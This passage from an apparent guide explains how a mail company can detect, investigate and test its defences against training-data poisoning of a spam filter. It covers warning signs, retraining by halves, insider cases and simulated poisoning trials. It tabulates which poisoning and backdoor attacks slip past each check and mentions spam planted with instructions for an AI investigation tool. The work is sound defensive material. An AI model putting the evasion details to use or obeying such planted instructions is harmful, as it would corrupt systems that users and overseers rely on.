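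- **A record of each message's source.** This doesn't detect poison, but if the team later finds one bad message, it can remove everything else from that source and retrain.

### Which attacks each warning sign can reveal

The table applies the three warning signs to the mail filter. The ratings assume the company uses a fixed accuracy baseline, records the number of training steps, signs its dataset versions and compares label changes every week. "Sometimes visible" means the result depends on the attack's size or method.

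| Attack | Accuracy on the trusted test set | Training time and steps | Unauthorised data changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many false labels added to stored data at once | Visible if the damage is well above normal variation, otherwise sometimes visible | Not visible | Visible |
| False labels added slowly to stored data | Sometimes visible | Not visible | Sometimes visible |
| A backdoor added to a signed dataset version | Not visible | Not visible | Visible |
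| Training code that relabels or skips messages | Sometimes visible | Sometimes visible | Not visible |
| Untargeted poison in incoming mail | Sometimes visible | Sometimes visible | Not visible |
| A backdoor in incoming mail | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| False labels in both the training data and the test set | Not visible | Not visible | Sometimes visible |
| A backdoor in a downloaded model | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |

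## Investigating an alert and testing the monitoring

When the Saturday change sets off an alert, the company at first knows only that the new mail filter scored 96.5%. It then has to find out why without destroying evidence, accusing the wrong person or leaving employees with a bad filter.

### The order of work

A sensible order for the mail company would be:

1. Hold the new model and keep the last good one in service.
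2. Copy the data, the model and the logs before anyone repairs anything.
3. Rule out known faults.
4. Find the cause, by retraining if necessary.
5. Decide what to do about the model, the data and the accounts involved.
6. Restore normal service and monitor it more closely for a few weeks.

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before taking steps to limit the damage from an incident. The team can still hold a release first, because that doesn't alter any evidence. If the bad filter were already sorting mail, the team should copy its file before replacing it. Copying a model this small takes seconds.

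The team should suspend automatic deletion and copy dataset versions 51 and 52, the training code and settings, the scheduler's records, the audit log and the filter's outputs for the test messages. Someone outside the training team should keep the copies, with their digests and a list of everyone who handles them, so the company can later show that nobody changed them. If investigators use an AI tool to read the evidence, they should run it in isolation, since CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools too. For example, a spam message in the dataset could contain instructions for the tool.

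Most alerts should end at the third step, because attacks are rare. The team scores last week's filter again, compares both filters on recent mail, and checks the number of rows and training steps. It also asks whether anyone has changed a software library or moved the data.

Sotiropoulos illustrates the process with a fraud detection model. After a 20% rise in fraud signals, the team investigates, isolates the recent training data, finds skewed entries and goes back to an earlier model. He also recommends a manual fallback until a tested model is available. The mail company would need such a fallback if last week's filter were also suspect. It could use an older filter and let employees report the spam that gets through.

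Guidance written specifically for poisoning is less complete. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* describes the framework's playbooks, or step-by-step response plans, as including containment and recovery, but the sample playbook for poisoned training data has neither. In that playbook, a program scans the dataset for shifts and odd labels, then a person reviews the results and judges how likely poisoning is. A company that adopted it would have to add its own steps for holding the release, testing the cause and restoring the labels.

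### When a colleague may be at fault

In the invented log, the Saturday edits came from the account `eng-07`, so the engineer's own team shouldn't investigate alone. In January 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommended handling such cases with a group that may include human resources, lawyers, information security, physical security and operations (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*, 2026). The group can bring in outside investigators or the police. It should keep its records confidential and share information only with people who need it.

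At the mail company, the engineers who repair the dataset need to know which labels to restore, but not whose account changed them. Nobody whose account appears in the suspicious entries should handle the evidence. The company can suspend the `eng-07` account at once without accusing anyone, because it would do the same if an employee's password had been stolen. Lawyers and human resources should decide when to interview the engineer and what the company may lawfully search.

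Someone also needs the authority to take a model out of service. In CoSAI's example, an incident commander is accountable for that decision and consults the legal team, and engineers carry it out. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assigns incident response and security testing to one specialist role. That is practical for ordinary incidents, but the company needs a substitute in case the specialist's own account comes under suspicion.

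### Combining the signs

Several weak signs of tampering can together be strong evidence. To combine them, the team needs to know how often each sign occurs in tampered runs and in clean ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the sign's likelihood ratio. If the signs are independent, the team multiplies the odds of tampering by each ratio in turn.

The table does this with illustrative figures, starting from one tampered run in 10,000.

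| Evidence | Tampered runs that show it | Clean runs that show it | Ratio | Odds of tampering so far | Chance of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Accuracy alarm | 80% | 1% | 80 | 80 to 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Normal training time | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 76 to 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Unexplained bulk write in the log | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 37,900 to 9,999 | 79% |

The normal training time hardly changes the odds of tampering, because most tampering leaves training time unchanged. The bulk write raises them a great deal because clean runs almost never have one, even though only half of tampered runs do. This sign is narrower than the large unapproved edit in the earlier drift example, because it counts only writes that nobody can explain after the team has asked everyone who might know.

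If the team searched the log and found no such write, the chance of tampering would fall by about half, to 0.4%. Some chance would remain because the attacker could have used the training code or sent poisoned mail instead.

The 79% depends on figures the company knows only roughly. If unexplained bulk writes occurred in 0.5% of clean runs instead of 0.1%, the chance would be 43%. If that rate stayed at 0.1% but only one run in 100,000 were tampered with, the chance would be 27%. The calculation is good for deciding which alerts to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for dismissing someone.

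### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong answer when one event can produce several signs. Suppose the Saturday change sets off two alarms, one for overall accuracy and one for accuracy on spam, each with a ratio of 80. Multiplying by 80 twice would raise the chance of tampering from 0.01% to 39%, which is too high because the second alarm mostly counts the same mistakes as the first. The log entries and the comparison of dataset versions also describe the same 20,000 edits, so the team should count them as one sign.

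The accuracy alarm and the bulk write can also share an innocent cause, such as the botched correction mentioned earlier. The team should therefore ask how common such writes are in clean runs that have already set off an accuracy alarm. If $A$ is the alarm and $B$ the write, the correct ratio for the write is

$$\frac{P(B \mid A, \text{tampered})}{P(B \mid A, \text{clean})}.$$

Suppose 1% of clean runs with an alarm contain an unexplained write, and the figure for tampered runs is still 50%. The ratio then falls from 500 to 50, and the chance of tampering falls from 79% to 27%.

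The company may have too few cases to measure this, because perhaps only one of its roughly 104 false alarms a year would coincide with an unexplained write. When two signs could plausibly share a cause, a cautious team uses only the stronger one.

### Retraining to find the cause

The accuracy drop and the suspicious edit happened in the same week, which could be a coincidence. The team can test whether the edit caused the drop by retraining the filter with one thing changed at a time.

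The team first trains on version 51, last week's data, with this week's code and settings. The new model scores 97.0%, so the code and the machines can still produce a normal filter. The team then restores the version 51 labels on the 20,000 messages edited on Saturday, leaves the rest of version 52 unchanged, and trains on it. This model also scores 97.0%, so the week's 50,000 new messages can't explain the drop, and the edits probably do.

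Other results would have pointed elsewhere:

| Version 51 | Version 52 without the edits | Most likely cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 97.0% | 97.0% | The Saturday edits |
| 97.0% | 96.5% | Something else that is new in version 52 |
| 96.5% | 96.5% | The code, the settings or the machines |
| 96.5% | 97.0% | Unclear, so the team should repeat both runs |

Code that relabels messages as it loads them would give the third result, because it would damage both versions. The team could then train on version 51 with last week's code.

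These two runs take 6 hours and 40 minutes, but one run of each kind may not be enough. A gap of 0.5 points between single runs is only 2.4 standard deviations, as in the earlier comparison of two Sundays' scores. If the team trained three models with the edits and three without, the same gap between the averages would be about four standard deviations. The team already has one model of each kind, so training the other four would take a little over 13 hours.

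The team should also have two people relabel a sample of the edited messages without seeing the old or new label. If they agree with the Saturday labels, the edits were corrections, and the trusted test set may contain the same mistakes the edits fixed.

A return to 97.0% shows that the edits lowered accuracy. It doesn't rule out a backdoor elsewhere in the data.

### Searching by halves

If the log is incomplete, the team may know that version 52 is worse than version 51 without having any particular edit to suspect. It could then divide the changes between the versions into 64 batches, for example by source and day, and search for the bad one:

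1. Apply half of the batches to version 51 and train a model.
2. If accuracy falls, the bad batch is in that half. Otherwise, it is in the other half.
3. Divide the half that contains it and repeat.

Each round halves the number of suspect batches, so 64 batches need six rounds ($2^6 = 64$). For the mail filter, six rounds take 20 hours of training, while testing each batch separately would take almost nine days on the same machines. The same method can find the week when a longer decline began, if the company has kept its old dataset versions.

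Training noise can send the search in the wrong direction. If the team treats any score below 96.75% as a drop, it will misjudge about 5% of rounds and make at least one error in about a quarter of searches. Training three models in each round and averaging their scores reduces the share of searches with an error to about 1%, but the search then takes 60 hours.

The method also assumes that one batch causes all the damage. If someone had spread the false labels evenly over all 64 batches, each half would lower accuracy by about 0.25 points in the first round, and the team couldn't tell which half to search next. It would do better to look for something the false labels have in common, such as the account that wrote them.

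Even six rounds may cost too much for a large language model. As an illustrative example, if a training run takes 30 days on 1,000 graphics processors at $2 an hour each, one run would cost $1.44 million. Six would cost about $8.6 million and take half a year. Few companies would spend that much on an alert that may well be false.

The team can also narrow the search with less compute. If the loss changed suddenly at a known step, the team can restart from a checkpoint saved before that step and leave out the suspect data, provided it recorded which data each batch contained. It can also train much smaller models on the same data. The earlier experiment in which 250 documents poisoned models of every tested size suggests that a small model could reproduce some attacks. A small model that shows no damage is weaker evidence than one that does, because the large model may have learned something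 the small one couldn't.

### Repairing the filter

The filter trained on version 52 without the Saturday edits is also a candidate for release. Before releasing it, the team should run the special tests for fake invoices and other high-risk mail, and check that the repaired dataset differs from version 52 only in the labels the team meant to restore. CoSAI recommends restoring service in stages, with extra monitoring and management approval at important points. The company could send a tenth of its mail through the new filter for a day before switching over completely.

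The repair has to cover more than one model. The team should find every other model trained on version 52 and check what else `eng-07` and `svc-import` changed, perhaps over the past year. It should replace the import job's credential and remove that account's permission to change labels.

If the team can't identify all the poisoned examples, it could add more clean data to reduce their influence. The NSA's joint guidance suggests this, but notes that it works only during training and only if there are few poisoned examples. It is a doubtful remedy for backdoors, given the experiment in which a hundred times as many clean examples made little difference. Restoring a version from before the attack is safer, even if the filter then misses some new kinds of spam.

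### Sabotage, a stolen account or a careless script

The company can repair the filter without knowing why someone changed the labels. The evidence so far fits at least three explanations: the engineer sabotaged the filter, an intruder used the engineer's account, or the engineer wrote a script to correct 200 newsletter labels and made a mistake in the line that selects the messages.

Retraining can't distinguish between these explanations, because 20,000 false labels do the same damage whatever caused them. The result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for any pair of explanations.

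Other records might help:

| What to look for | Sabotage | Stolen account | Careless script |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's activity at 14:02 on Saturday | Working on laptop-114 | Elsewhere, or unaware of the session | Working on laptop-114 |
| Login records | Normal | New location, or a login code the engineer didn't request | Normal |
| Earlier use of the import account | Little or none | Little or none | Regular use for repairs |
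| The script and its earlier drafts | No legitimate task behind it | Not among the engineer's files | A real task and a visible mistake |
| What happened afterwards | Attempts to delete files or log entries | More activity from the same intruder | The script is still there, or the engineer reported the problem |

None of these is conclusive. An intruder who controls the laptop remotely leaves normal login records, and a saboteur can write a script with a believable mistake. The log shows 40 equal batches of 500 labels, which suggests the program had a limit, but careful engineers and saboteurs both set limits.

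Evidence of preparation is harder to explain innocently. If the account had looked up the release threshold on Friday and trained several private models with different numbers of false labels, someone was probably trying to do damage without triggering the block. The company would still have to show who was using the account. Messages about a motive can help, as they did for prosecutors in the Beijing case.

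The explanations can also overlap. CISA's *Insider Threat 101 Fact Sheet* (2024) counts complacent and unintentional acts as insider threats, along with malicious ones. In a press release quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource*, the agency adds that negligence can create weaknesses for attackers to exploit. For example, an engineer might have carelessly left the import credential in a shared file, where an intruder found it.

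If the company can't settle the question from the records, it should say so in its report. It can still block the route used to make the edits, which is the right fix in all three cases. CoSAI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks to find improvements rather than assign blame. The company should keep that review separate from any disciplinary investigation, because engineers are unlikely to talk openly about their mistakes if their answers could get a colleague fired.

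### Testing the monitoring with deliberate errors

A company that has never had a known attack can't tell from experience whether its alerts would catch one. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises and separate exercises in which a team simulates data poisoning and evaluates detection, but it gives no method for the simulation and no results. Sotiropoulos refers readers to an AI tabletop exercise that CISA held in June 2024 with government and industry partners. Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented incident, can reveal that nobody knows who may take a model offline, but they can't measure how often an alarm goes off.

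To measure that, the mail company can insert known label errors into a copy of its pipeline. The copy needs its own storage and accounts, and its models must have no way to reach real mail. One person chooses the records at random, changes their labels and gives a sealed list of them to someone outside the team. The changes should come from an invented account so that nobody suspects a real colleague. The alerts go to the usual people, who don't know the date of the trial. Their manager knows enough about it to stop them from calling the police.

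The team can estimate how the accuracy alarm will perform. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that the damage is proportional to the number of false labels and that scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 points.

| False labels inserted | Average accuracy | Trials that send an alert (below 96.7%) | Trials that block release (below 96.55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
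| 5,000 | 96.875% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 96.75% | 37% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 96.5% | 91% | 63% |
| 40,000 | 96.0% | Nearly all | Nearly all |

By this estimate, checking accuracy alone would let through more than a third of attacks the size of the Saturday change. The weekly comparison of labels, with a limit of 3,000 unexplained changes, should block every trial with 5,000 or more. If any get through, the team will have found a fault in the comparison without suffering an attack.

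The number of trials limits how precisely the company can estimate its detection rate. With 20 trials, a measured rate of 63% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Even if all 20 trials set off an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Running 20 trials would take about 67 hours of training.

Trials are a poor way to measure rare false alarms, because 20 clean runs would probably produce none at the release threshold. The company's ordinary records are better, as long as someone has investigated each alarm and recorded its cause. In a year of 10,400 runs, a false alarm rate of 0.13% would produce about 14 false alarms.

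The company should also measure how long people take to respond. A rule on the audit log might detect the edits at 14:02 on Saturday, but if nobody opens the alert until 09:00 on Monday, the delay is 43 hours. Changing a threshold won't shorten that delay, but the company could pay someone to be on call, or keep every new model out of service until someone has dealt with the open alerts.

Random label changes are the simplest trial. The team could also add 1,000 false labels a week for two months, send changes through the labelling tool, or switch off the copy's logging for ten minutes. Some trials should have an innocent cause, such as a broken link counter or a batch of Portuguese mail, to see whether investigators mistake it for sabotage.

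After the trials, the team can adjust its thresholds. Raising the release threshold from 96.55% to 96.6% would increase the chance of detecting 20,000 false labels from 63% to 75%. It would also roughly triple the false alarms across the company's 200 models, from about one every four weeks to about three. Since the label comparison already catches changes of this size, the company might prefer to keep the current accuracy threshold. It should check any new threshold on fresh trials, because a threshold chosen to fit old results will look more effective on those results than it really is.

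The results also give the team better figures for combining signs. It can replace its guess that 80% of tampered runs set off an accuracy alarm with the rate measured in trials, and its guess of 1% for untampered runs with the rate from past clean runs. But employees can insert only the kinds of poison they think of, so the rate from trials probably overstates how well the monitoring would work against a skilled attacker. The company should restrict access to the detailed results, since they would show an insider which changes go unnoticed.
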